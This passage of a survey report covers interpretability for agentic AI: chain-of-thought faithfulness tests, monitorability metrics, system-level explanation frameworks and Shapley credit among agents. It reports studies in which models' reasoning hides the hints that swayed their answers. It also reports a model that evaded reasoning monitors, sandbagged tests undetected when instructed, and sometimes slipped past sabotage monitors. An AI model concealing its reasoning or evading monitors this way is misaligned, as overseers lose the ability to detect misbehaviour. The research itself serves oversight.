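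Even a well-tested mechanism may be only one of several that produce the behaviour. Most methods for finding circuits explain a single token, whereas a checker's written verdict may contain hundreds. Barez and colleagues warn that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour, because the model may compensate for a change to the mechanism, or the same intervention may fail in another setting.

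They ask whether understanding a model's internals makes it safer, and conclude that this common assumption is largely untested. In one discouraging study they cite, AI agents with tools for reading another model's activations predicted its behaviour in altered situations no better than agents that had only the transcripts. Mechanistic methods can support stronger claims than the other families, but so far they have done so mainly for small pieces of behaviour.

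### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can read this text without access to the model's activations. The model also uses the text as input when it produces the answer, so the text can be part of the calculation, unlike an explanation written afterward.

It can still be unfaithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list three ways this can happen, each of which requires a different test:

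- The model has effectively settled on an answer and then writes a justification. Researchers plant a clue that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing provides, but the words do not describe that computation. Researchers alter or shorten the reasoning and see whether performance falls as it should.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance falls when it shouldn't.

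Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports the design and results of an experiment from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an answer favoured by the user or one contained in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the rates of acknowledgement only modestly before they levelled off. In a further test, models were trained to exploit hints for reward, and their reasoning mentioned this in less than 2 per cent of cases.

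Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the rate depended more on model family and training method than on size. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young suggests that models suppress the information in their answers, but some of the omissions may occur simply because answers are much shorter than reasoning.

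These rates depend on how researchers classify cases. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A small difference between two models' rates may therefore mean little.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the hint test itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The paper's hints take the form "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", which might prompt a model to look again at option B and find a good argument for it. If the model then writes down that argument and relies on it, the text omits what prompted the second look but correctly describes the reasoning that followed. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence. The hint test is therefore better evidence of omission than of invented reasoning, though omission is what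 matters when checking whether a model defers to authority.

### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A supervisor may care more about whether the reasoning helps to catch misbehaviour than about whether it is a perfect record. Researchers call the first property *monitorability* and now measure it separately from the second, faithfulness. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by showing another model an answer with its reasoning and having it predict what the first model will answer to a slightly different question. The score depends on how much the reasoning improves those predictions.

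To measure monitorability, the researchers alter a model's input to change its answer, then test whether a monitor can detect the influence from the model's reasoning alone. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears. A monitor that caught 80 per cent and cleared 90 per cent would score 0.72, and one that flagged everything would score zero.

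Li and colleagues found that evidence that a model's stated reasoning affects its verdicts does not establish that the reasoning is correct. In the study of vulnerable code, they had evidence that an internal direction linked to the stated reasoning affected the model's verdicts. They then asked a jury of three language models to grade 59 of its analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer, but it agreed with the human grade only 42 per cent of the time. Labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched the human grade 53 per cent of the time. In one case, the model claimed that hidden null characters would cause a memory error. The jury accepted this, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions all stop at the first null character.

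A second study had the opposite result. A monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, but seven mechanistic analyses failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. A rule that used only the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success did not show that the model's reasoning was useful, let alone faithful. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to report how much better a monitor performs with the reasoning than without it.

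OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, so the results mostly show what the model can do when instructed.

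According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. None of the three companies publishes tests for all three kinds of unfaithfulness. Astra can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without writing any reasoning, and on those tasks a monitor that reads reasoning has nothing to read. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Auditors could examine activations, but the seven failed analyses suggest that this is not yet a dependable replacement.

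### Two meanings of "process-level"

Some authors use "process-level" for the steps of an agent's run: which tool it called, what the tool returned and what the agent did next. Here the term covers only how a single model arrived at an output, because the two kinds of account need different evidence. The steps of a run can be read from the execution log. In the rebooking example, however detailed that log was, it would not settle whether the checker considered the fare class. A model inside an agentic system can be patched or probed, but the results describe only that model.

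Written reasoning is easy to misclassify because it often appears in the log. If the planner writes "the fare is changeable, so I will search for Thursday flights", the log is good evidence that the planner wrote this sentence before the search, but whether the belief about the fare caused the search is a question about the planner's computation. An engineer could test this by changing the sentence to "the fare is not changeable" and checking whether the planner still searches.

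## The case for a separate system-level category

An engineer investigating the failed rebooking could score the words in the retriever's query, probe the planner's activations and patch the checker's attention heads. She would then have a sound explanation of each model, but might still be unable to tell the operations manager why the booking failed. Zhu and colleagues base their case for a separate category on this kind of situation. They accept that integrated gradients, saliency maps and sparse autoencoders work on individual neural networks inside an agentic system, especially those that process its inputs, but they find the results difficult to combine.

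### Three mismatches

Explanations of different components come in different units. A saliency map scores pixels, attention weights score tokens, and an execution record lists actions. In the rebooking, the engineer might find that the word "changing" added 0.4 to the retriever's score for the old page, and that one attention head accounted for 80 per cent of the stored note's effect on the checker. She can't compare these numbers to decide which component to repair.

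The same problem can arise within one model, since a score for a word can't be compared with a score for a training example. Measuring every fault by its effect on the outcome of the run provides a common unit, but it requires changing one component and running the whole assistant again, which is already an experiment on the system.

Errors also surface long after they occur. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a perception error at step t limits the reasoning at t+2, influences the choice of tool at t+4 and causes a failed action at t+7. An investigator could explain each choice and find it reasonable given its input. Similarly, explaining the checker's approval would not reveal why the stored note was wrong. Feedback makes errors harder to trace, because a component's output can later become part of its own input.

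The third mismatch comes from concurrent runs, which can mix their records. Suppose two travellers use the assistant at once, one with a flexible ticket and one with a basic-economy ticket. If their runs share a memory store and the notes carry no customer number, the planner could read the first traveller's "$75 fee" while handling the second's request. Engineers can prevent this by attaching a request number to every entry, but that doesn't help much when runs compete for resources. If fifty other requests slow down the reservation system and a fare check times out, the cause is outside the failed run's own record.

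### Do system failures reduce to component explanations?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations of individual components do not add up to an explanation of the whole system's behaviour. They want new methods that trace causes across steps, follow errors over time, translate between types of explanation and separate concurrent runs. They also argue that Shapley values make little sense for components that cannot run without one another.

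On a modest reading, the conclusion is that explanations of individual components leave out the connections between them. Even if the checker approves plans that match the stored note, and the memory store keeps notes without dates, those facts don't explain the failure without an account of how the superseded rule reached the store. On a strong reading, even someone who understood every component and connection could not explain the failure.

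Zhu and colleagues' phrase "emergent failure modes" suggests the strong reading, but their three mismatches support only the modest one, because each describes information that is missing or hard to combine. The modest reading may still be all they need. An account of what passed between components has a different subject from an account of any one model, so it can reasonably have a separate name.

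*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) also calls for system-level explanations and adds that they must cover the relationship among users, agents and outside digital resources. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in multi-agent systems, agrees that single-model techniques do not directly trace which agent did what, but it still recommends starting with LIME and SHAP and treating a signal from another agent as a "feature".

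Zhu and colleagues would also judge a system-level explanation by whether it helps people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately it represents a model's internals. This could reward explanations that are persuasive but false. To guard against that, they would have domain experts carry out realistic oversight tasks and measure whether the resulting interventions make the system safer. This would catch many false explanations, but a repair can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. If the airline deleted its whole document archive, the $75 fee would disappear even if the engineer had blamed the wrong page. Zhu and colleagues also suggest benchmarks with planted faults, which would let researchers check a diagnosis against a known cause.

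### Models and the systems that act

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw a similar distinction, starting from the philosophy of science, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They separate a language model, which is the network alone, from a language-model *system*, which is software that uses such a network to produce something useful. The simplest system adds only a rule for choosing the next token, while more complex ones add tools, automated prompts or other models.

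They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

- *Model-level*: the explanation covers the network in isolation.
- *Ontic*: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- *Causal-mechanistic*: it follows a continuous chain from cause to effect.
- *Falsifiable*: evidence could prove it wrong.

Only the first property excludes systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone could study a whole system causally and mechanistically, and they say the field focuses on single models for historical reasons. They see an opportunity for a new field of system-level explanation, which might build on mechanistic work.

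They want a separate system-level category because "though models may think, only systems behave". If the checker's network gives the word "approve" a probability of 95 per cent, the surrounding software still has to select the word, treat it as permission and call the reservation tool before anything happens to the booking. A mechanistic study of the network could fully explain the probability without covering any of those steps.

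Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw on the *extended mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers' argument that thinking can extend into objects outside the head, such as a notebook. Similarly, an internal feature of a model might only point to something elsewhere in the system. The planner's activations might represent "the fare rule is in the memory store" without representing the rule itself, in which case no analysis of those activations would recover the $75 fee. Multi-agent systems may also behave like flocks of birds or markets, which are hard to understand by studying their members one at a time.

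These are good reasons to distinguish a network from the software around it, but that distinction does not separate agentic systems from simpler ones. Even a chatbot that always picks the most likely next word counts as a system under this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also class reading a model's chain of thought as system-level explanation, because the text comes from running the network many times. This report classes it as process-level explanation.

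### The argument from systems theory

Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that people who evaluate models in isolation will underestimate both the abilities and the risks of agentic systems built from them. Systems theory studies how complex wholes arise from interactions among their parts, and researchers have applied it to cells, organisations and control systems.

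Their argument depends on a definition of *functional agency*, which a system has if it meets three conditions:

1. It uses information from its environment to generate actions towards an objective.
2. It represents how actions relate to outcomes.
3. It adapts when that relationship changes, so that it keeps performing at least as well.

A thermostat meets only the first condition. Other systems meet all three to different degrees. A self-driving car, for instance, models how steering affects its position, while a person can also imagine what would have happened after a different turn. Miehling and colleagues argue that a system can have more functional agency than any of its parts, because tools, memory and communication supply what the parts lack.

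In the simplest example, one agent divides a task and gives another agent a subgoal. Each agent can choose only how to pursue the goal it receives, but together they have set one of their own goals. As the chain of subgoals grows, the user's original request constrains each new subgoal less. If the last agent does something the user never wanted, an explanation of that agent may show only that it followed its instructions.

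An investigator could still trace the unwanted subgoal to the agent that set it and the message that passed it on. The example therefore supports the claim that connections matter, but it does not show that the pair's behaviour cannot be explained in terms of its members. Another of their concerns is that many automated decisions, each with little risk, could add up to a large risk that a review of any single decision would miss.

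Miehling and colleagues also suggest how more advanced abilities might emerge. Agents might develop causal reasoning by predicting the results of their actions and learning from the errors, and they might get better at noticing their own mistakes by telling each other how confident they are. The paper draws these ideas from psychology and neuroscience and presents them as possible routes, but reports no experiments on agentic systems. Its low estimate of language models' causal reasoning dates from early 2025, but its argument about interaction does not depend on that estimate.

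### Nine families of explanation, extended to agents

Chaduvula and colleagues base a classification on the contrast between models and agents. They list nine families of explanation and state what each would have to add for an agentic system.

| Family | Role for a standalone model | What it needs for an agentic system |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and saliency | Score the inputs behind one prediction | Explain each action, and connect it to the plan and the choice of tool |
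| Attention analysis | Follow the influence of tokens on the output | Track how attention shifts between planning, retrieval and execution |
| Concept-based methods | Test whether activations encode a concept | Cover goals, constraints and intended tool use |
| Mechanistic methods | Find the internal mechanism behind a prediction | Include interactions with memory, tools and retrieval |
| Reasoning and interaction logs | Give a readable reason for one output | Link reasoning to actions and observations, in a log that can be replayed |
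| Evidence and provenance | Show the retrieved evidence for an output | Show which evidence drove which action, and how retrieval errors spread |
| Counterfactuals | Find a small input change that alters a prediction | Consider other plans, tool calls and branches |
| Verification | Check an explanation, as an option | Check every explanation, including by replaying the run |
| Interactive methods | Not applicable | Intervene on state, tool access or observations over several turns |

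Eight of the nine families appear in both settings, although Chaduvula and colleagues argue for a sharp break between the two. The table supports extending the old categories at least as well as it supports creating a new one. Even the "not applicable" in the last row depends on their definition of the static setting as a single prediction. For interactive methods, they cite a paper by Kim and colleagues in which a user questions a single language model.

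Some extensions are much harder than others. For attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues say that scores for one step can be informative if they come with the actions the agent could have taken, the state that shaped its choice, and a way to combine the explanations of single steps into an account of the run. The engineer could list the planner's alternatives, such as refusing the change or offering to cancel the ticket, and read the state from a good log. The third requirement is the combination problem that Zhu and colleagues describe, which the table lists without a solution.

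The nine families are also not alternatives to one another. Attribution and counterfactuals are kinds of explanation, logs are records that many explanations use, and verification checks all of them. An engineer who replays the failed rebooking with the current fare rules produces a counterfactual and verifies an explanation in the same experiment.

### The minimal explanation packet

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend delivering explanations in a *minimal explanation packet*, because a plausible account of a long run is easy to write and hard to check. The packet contains the explanation itself (which they call the artifact), the evidence and context behind it, and signs of whether it is reliable. One of their examples is a model that sorts job adverts into IT and non-IT. The right-hand column applies the same format to the rebooking.

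| Part | Job-advert model | Failed rebooking |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact | SHAP scores for the words in one advert | A step-by-step account linking the superseded rules to the rejected change |
| Evidence and context | The advert, the predicted label and the model's confidence | The request, the retrieved page, the stored note, and each tool call with its result |
| Verification | Whether the top words keep their ranks when the advert changes slightly | Whether the log shows violations such as inconsistent state, and whether a replay gives the same result |

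The packet would help the operations manager by letting her check the account against the retrieved page. But it is a format for reporting explanations, and because it works for both kinds of system, it does not define a separate category. It also does not solve the problem of units. A packet can include a heat map beside a tool log, but somebody still has to work out how the two are related.

Raza and colleagues propose a packet of the same name to serve as a record for auditors. It includes a summary of the plan, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and *hashes* of the evidence (short fingerprints that change if a document changes). An auditor could use a hash to confirm which version of the fare rules the retriever had returned, but would need a further test to find out whether the planner relied on it.

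No user study has tested either proposal. Chaduvula and colleagues had a language model check logs from 83 benchmark tasks for violations. This tested one kind of verification signal, but not whether the complete packet helps anyone diagnose a failure. They also did not test systems in which several agents coordinate, where the case for a separate category is strongest.

### ATLIS

In *Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues develop the system-level view into a plan for operating agentic systems. They argue that developers should build interpretability alongside new abilities instead of adding it after something fails, and that the work must continue for as long as the system is in use. They also argue that behaviour, internal mechanisms, coordination and safety each need different methods.

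The Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto, developed the Agentic Trajectory and Layered Interpretability Stack (ATLIS), a framework that combines five layers of analysis with five stages of deployment. The institute's chart, *Agentic Lifecycle & Integrated Interpretability Stack for Agentic Systems*, lists a task for each combination.

| Layer | Before deployment | Deployment | Normal operation | Incident | Afterwards |
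|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behavioural monitoring | Benchmark expected behaviour | Record normal tool use and timing | Watch for deviations | Classify the failure and isolate the actions involved | Update alarm thresholds |
| 2. Mechanistic circuit analysis | Map circuits that are prone to failure | Record normal activations | Sample critical decisions | Trace the failure to internal parts | Adjust those circuits |
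| 3. Abstraction-level bridging | Link circuits to expected plans | Record how planning and memory use map to circuits | Compare reasoning with expected patterns | Find the planning or memory steps that went wrong | Update the links |
| 4. Multi-agent analysis | Specify how agents communicate and delegate | Start tracking messages and shared resources | Watch for coordination faults | Decide whether one agent or an interaction failed | Revise the coordination rules |
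| 5. Safety and alignment | Set limits and escalation rules | Keep people overseeing decisions | Log, warn, block or shut down | Contain the harm and bring in people | Revise the limits |

Lessons staff learn from an incident feed back into the earlier stages through two loops, one that adjusts the monitoring and one that revises the safety limits. The layers also differ in how much computation they need. According to the Vector Institute, continuous behavioural monitoring needs little, while extracting full circuits needs a lot. ATLIS therefore keeps the monitoring running and saves the more computationally intensive analysis for incidents.

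### The palliative-care case

The paper illustrates ATLIS with an agentic system whose palliative care referrals begin to diverge. Layer 1 flags the change in behaviour. Layers 2 to 4 trace it to how the system weights its memory and to a handoff. Layer 5 checks the safety limits and escalates to a clinician.

*Position* uses the case to argue that methods centred on one model would miss the problem, because it develops through interactions over time and not in a single output. The argument is persuasive about detection, since each referral could look defensible while the overall pattern shifted, and SHAP scores for one patient would not reveal a trend. But a monthly chart of referral rates might reveal the shift without any interpretability method.

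The case assigns the diagnosis to layers 2 to 4 together, but "memory weighting" could refer to either of two faults that need different investigations. The memory store might rank older notes too low, which an engineer could see in the rankings and correct without studying any model's internals. Or the store might return the right notes and the language model might give them too little weight, in which case she would need something like circuit analysis. The case doesn't specify which to investigate first, although one investigation could take an afternoon and the other weeks. Because the case is only an illustration, it isn't evidence that ATLIS would find the cause in a working hospital.

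Behavioural monitoring could have missed the source of the failed rebooking because it compares a run with what the system normally does. If the superseded fare rules were already in the airline's archive when staff recorded the baseline, retrieving them and storing the $75 fee would count as normal. The first visible deviation would be the rejection at step 4. The safety layer could have caught the error at step 3 only if the airline had already required the checker to consult the current fare rules.

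### ATLIS as a classification

The five layers divide methods by different properties. "Mechanistic circuit analysis" describes the object of study, "multi-agent analysis" the scale, "safety and alignment" the purpose, and "bridging" a link between two levels of description. Speith criticised older taxonomies for presenting unlike properties as alternatives, and the same criticism applies here. The deployment stages are more consistent, since they all refer to when a method is used.

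*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) shows how one method can belong to several layers. It describes probes trained on sparse autoencoder features to predict, before an agent acts, whether it needs a tool and how risky the tool call would be. The probes predicted both on new trajectories from two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They belong in layer 2 because they read a model's internals. They also fit layer 1 because they monitor decisions as they happen, and the risk probe serves the purpose of layer 5.

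Raza and colleagues avoid this overlap by asking separately what people inspect, why, how, when and for whom. In their scheme, the probe for risk inspects tool calls, uses a mechanistic method and operates during the run. Readers can then compare the probe with a log-based alarm that inspects the same tool calls at the same time by a different method. Shaina Raza is an author of both schemes, so they may differ because one is meant to organise a literature and the other to organise work.

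Some overlap between the layers is harmless when they are used to organise work. A hospital's monitoring and safety teams, for example, could use the same probe. Overlap would matter more if the layers became a checklist. *Position* asks regulators to require system-level evidence, and a company could use one probe to claim to have covered three of the five layers without examining anything that passed between its agents.

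### What researchers have tried

The case for a separate category has been argued much more thoroughly than it has been tested. Zhu and colleagues support their three mismatches by reasoning and by citing other work. The most relevant study they cite, by Ramesh Manuvinakurike and others in 2025, found that written reasoning in an agentic pipeline neither improved the outputs nor helped users understand the system. This is evidence against one existing method, but it does not establish that a system-level method would have done better.

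Researchers have run counterparts to some pieces of ATLIS on agents. The probes in *Beyond the Black Box* still gave useful signals in live replays and on a different benchmark. The probe for tool need was most reliable at catching cases where the agent should have called a tool but did not. The risk probe needed more care when the set of tools changed. Removing features changed the probes' readings, which shows what the probes depend on but not what the agent's decision depends on. Each probe reads one model before one action, so it is closer to a process-level method placed inside an agentic system than to an explanation of the system.

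*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) offers a shared set of codes for monitoring agents' behaviour, such as planning or reflecting. In recorded runs, the codes distinguished agents that solve single mathematics problems from multi-agent systems that work on whole software repositories. They also showed a pattern in which an agent submitted its work without verifying it, which the study treats as a possible sign of failure, not a proven cause.

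The study suggests that researchers could next probe a model's activations for states that match codes such as "planning". This would be a first version of the bridging layer, because it would connect an agent's visible behavior to its model's computation. It would still leave out the memory store, the tools and the other agents, so it could help explain why the planner wrote "changeable, $75 fee" at step 1 but not how that note led to the checker's approval at step 3.

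## Can credit be divided among tools and agents?

The Shapley formula requires only a list of contributors and a score for how well each subset of them performs. If it could divide credit for the result of a run among the planner, the retriever and the checker, an older category of interpretability methods would already provide part of what people want from a system-level explanation.

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why this cannot produce meaningful credit in an agentic system. First, most subsets of a pipeline either can't run or are certain to fail. For example, a planner has nothing to plan if the component that reads the request is missing. Second, the components complement one another, so their effects on performance multiply instead of adding up.

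### Components that need one another

Suppose a system scores 1 when its retriever, planner and executor are all present, and 0 otherwise. If the components are added one at a time, the score stays at 0 until the last one is added, and that component gets credit for the whole 1. Each component comes last in two of the six possible orders, so its average credit is 1/3. The orders are used only to compute this average, so the executor never actually has to run before the planner.

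Now suppose a planner needs either of two executors, A or B:

| Order of arrival | Component that turns failure into success |
|---|---|
| Planner, A, B | A |
| Planner, B, A | B |
| A, planner, B | Planner |
| B, planner, A | Planner |
| A, B, planner | Planner |
| B, A, planner | Planner |

The planner gets 4/6, or 2/3, and each executor gets 1/6. Leave-one-out, which removes one component at a time, gives the planner 1 and each executor 0, because the system still succeeds with either executor removed. For the first system, leave-one-out gives all three components 1, so the credit adds up to 3 for a single success.

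Credit can therefore be divided among complementary components. It can also be divided when some subsets of components are certain to fail, because those subsets can be scored 0. The rebooking assistant's five components form 32 subsets, and 24 of them can never change a booking because they lack the planner, the tool executor or both. The Shapley value can still be calculated with those 24 scored 0.

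Dividing credit this way may not be very informative, though, because in a chain where every component is necessary, all of them get equal shares regardless of quality. If a planner does its part correctly 90 per cent of the time and an executor 80 per cent, the system succeeds 72 per cent of the time and each gets 0.36, although the executor fails twice as often. An engineer could not use these shares to decide which component to improve.

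### What a partial system does

One solution is to replace a component with a simpler version instead of removing it. Suppose the older planner was right 60 per cent of the time and the older executor 70 per cent:

| | Older executor | Current executor |
|---|---|---|
| Older planner | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Current planner | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The current planner adds 0.21 or 0.24, depending on the executor, for an average of 0.225. The current executor adds 0.06 or 0.09, for an average of 0.075. Although performance is multiplicative, these shares add up to the total improvement of 0.30, and the current planner accounts for most of that improvement.

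*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method for teams of agents. Its example team has a planner, a database agent and an analyst. To find out how the team would have done without the database agent, an investigator replays the recorded run up to that agent's first turn. From there, the other agents write new messages, while a *baseline* output replaces the database agent's output. The baseline could be nothing or the output of a fixed reference model. An evaluator scores the final answer from 0 to 1. Because a baseline can replace any agent's output, the investigator can run every subset of the team.

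Exact shares for ten agents would take up to 1,024 replays. Yang and colleagues suggest sampling some of the orders of arrival instead, and 20 sampled orders would need about 200 replays. They also divide each agent's credit φ among its k messages. A judge, which can be a language model, labels each message +1 if it furthers the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it works against it and 0 if it does neither. The message's share is

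φ × [1/k + λ(s − s̄)],

where s is the label, s̄ is the agent's average label and λ sets how much the labels matter. An agent with a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1 would get 0.38, 0.20 and 0.02 for them if λ is 0.3. These shares are less well supported than the agent's total, because they depend on a judge's opinion and not on replaying the run without each message.

The choice of baseline can change the answer, as it can in feature attribution. Suppose a traveller with a flexible ticket asks for a change that the airline allows. Removing the checker could mean that every proposed change goes straight to the reservation system, so the request still succeeds and the checker gets no credit. It could also mean that no change goes through without approval, so the request fails and the checker counts as indispensable. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is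 critical when agents have different specialities. Their theoretical paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how much the shares would vary in practice.

Some systems avoid this difficulty because any subset of their members can work. In *Compositional RL*, Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) studied groups of language models that debate, combine their answers or pass each question to one member. They set the score of an empty group at zero or at chance. Across five pools of models, twelve ways of collaborating and twelve datasets, they compared each model's score alone with the drop in the group's score when they removed it. When they grouped the results by pool and type of collaboration, the two measures had no significant relationship in 12 of the 15 combinations and a weak one in the other three.

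This supports the view that testing a model in isolation gives little information about what it adds to a system. However, part of the result may come from the measure. Feng and colleagues used leave-one-out, and removing one strong model changes little if others have the same knowledge. They also calculated exact Shapley values for a pool of four models. The two measures had a correlation of 0.66, but a rank correlation of only 0.42. Leave-one-out values were nearly always lower, as expected when models can substitute for one another.

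### Scoring tools by how much the answer changes

Tools are often easier to remove than other components, because an agent without a calculator, for example, can still answer a question. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses this to score the tools of a single agent. It records the agent's answer with all its tools, then reruns the agent with smaller sets of tools and values each set by how close in meaning the new answer is to the original. With eight tools, the method needs about 130 runs instead of 256, because it tests the removal of each tool and then samples half of the remaining sets.

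Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on queries from API-Bank, a benchmark with working tools. The scores were stable when she repeated the calculation. She then added four irrelevant tools, such as a music player and a hotel booking service, to three core ones. The tool each query called for scored 0.53 on average, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant tools. It ranked first for six of the seven queries.

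In another test, removing the highest-scoring tool lowered the similarity by an average of 0.67, while removing the lowest-scoring one lowered it by 0.05. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because AgentSHAP already calculates the scores from the effect of removing each tool.

The larger problem is that AgentSHAP measures similarity to the full answer rather than correctness. For the query "Calculate (5+6)\*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98, although GPT-4o-mini should be able to work out 33 without help. A method based on correctness might have given the calculator almost no credit. If the rebooking assistant wrongly told a traveller that her change would cost $75, AgentSHAP would probably give the document search a high score, because the answer would have been different without it. That score would help someone trace the false claim, but it might also lead a manager to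 think the search was working well.

AgentSHAP shows that one can calculate Shapley values for optional tools. It doesn't test the pipeline objection, because the agent can produce an answer with any subset of its tools. Horovicz notes that the method doesn't capture the order of tool calls or directly measure what tools achieve together.

### Dividing credit from one recorded run

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid running partial systems altogether. Their method works from the record of a single run:

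1. A grading rubric lists the points that the final answer should make and how much each is worth.
2. A language model traces each point in the answer back to the earlier statements that support it, and notes which agent produced them.
3. The method turns these links into a logical rule stating which sets of agents are enough to support the point, and drops redundant routes.
4. It applies the Shapley formula to the rule.

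In one of their examples, four agents handle a patient with chest pain. Agent A extracts the patient's details and symptoms. B uses these to diagnose a heart attack and to halve the usual dose of a blood thinner because the patient's weight is low. C reaches the same diagnosis directly from the original record. D combines the diagnosis and the dose into a prescription. The diagnosis is worth 10 points and requires either A and B or C alone. The prescription is worth 20 points and requires A, B and D.

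| Agent | Share of diagnosis | Share of prescription | Total | Points lost without the agent, according to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 20 |
| B | 1.67 | 6.67 | 8.33 | 20 |
| C | 6.67 | 0 | 6.67 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 20 |

C gets most of the credit for the diagnosis because it could have made the diagnosis alone. It gets none for the prescription because the dose requires A and B, which can also supply the diagnosis. The shares add up to the 30 points available. The losses in the last column add up to 60, and C's loss is zero.

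The rules describe what supported the answer in this run, but the answer may have been the same without a particular agent. If A had been missing, for example, B might have found the patient's weight in the original record. Jiang and colleagues tested some of the links by removing the supporting statements and running the receiving agent again. The statement that supposedly depended on them then appeared in only 2 per cent of runs, compared with 96 per cent originally. The test confirmed 149 of 160 links, but it could not reveal links that the language model had missed. Different language models often produced very different links from the same records, although the resulting rankings of agents had correlations above 0.8.

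### The HealthBench test

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with exact Shapley values on 50 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with grading rubrics. Three agents worked on each case, and the researchers scored all seven non-empty subsets of agents to get the exact values.

| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Average error, in rubric points | Model calls per case |
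|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Semantic Cooperative Games | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| A language model's direct estimate | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |

The method was more accurate than either low-compute alternative and needed a seventh of the calls required for exact values. In a version with four agents, its rank correlation fell to 0.665, still higher than leave-one-out's 0.443, and it used 13.8 calls instead of 207.

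However, the three agents worked independently on separate parts of each question, and the system combined their answers afterwards. Jiang and colleagues chose this design so that ordinary Shapley values would be well defined. Every subset of agents could therefore run, so the experiment does not address Zhu and colleagues' objection about pipelines.

The "exact" values were also not fully certain, because a language model graded the answers. When the researchers repeated the grading on a sample of 206 rubric items, the model gave split verdicts on 22 per cent of them for at least one subset of agents. The researchers excluded ambiguous items from the main comparison, which made the reference values more reliable but also removed cases that users of the method would have to deal with.

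### Four workflows with dependent agents

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues used agents that did depend on one another. They built four workflows, for summarising meetings, answering numerical questions, applying legal rules and giving safe medical advice. Each had five agents and 50 cases. In the numerical workflow, one agent found the relevant values, a second found the calculation rule, a third did the calculation, a fourth explained the answer, and a fifth passed it on unchanged.

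The researchers had no exact shares to compare with, so they inserted false information into one agent's work at a time and measured how far the final score fell. They also tried removing each agent. If the shares reflect importance, damaging an agent with a large share should lower the score more.

| Workflow | Weak error | Medium error | Strong error | Agent removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summaries | 0.718 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 |
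| Numerical questions | 0.667 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Legal rules | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Medical advice | 0.564 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.667 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.868 | 0.868 | 0.810 |

The numbers are rank correlations between the agents' shares and the damage. They are encouraging, but each is based on the average results of only five agents. One of the five always passed the answer on unchanged, so it had no share and caused no measured damage, which made agreement easier. Without that agent, the mean correlation for medium errors drops from 0.868 to 0.75, calculated from the published averages.

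In the medical workflow, an agent's measured importance also depended heavily on the type of intervention. The agent that chose the next step had 22 per cent of the credit. It accounted for 32 per cent of the total damage when the researchers inserted medium errors, but 78 per cent when they removed agents. It would therefore seem by far the most important agent if judged by removal, but about as important as two others if judged by inserted errors.

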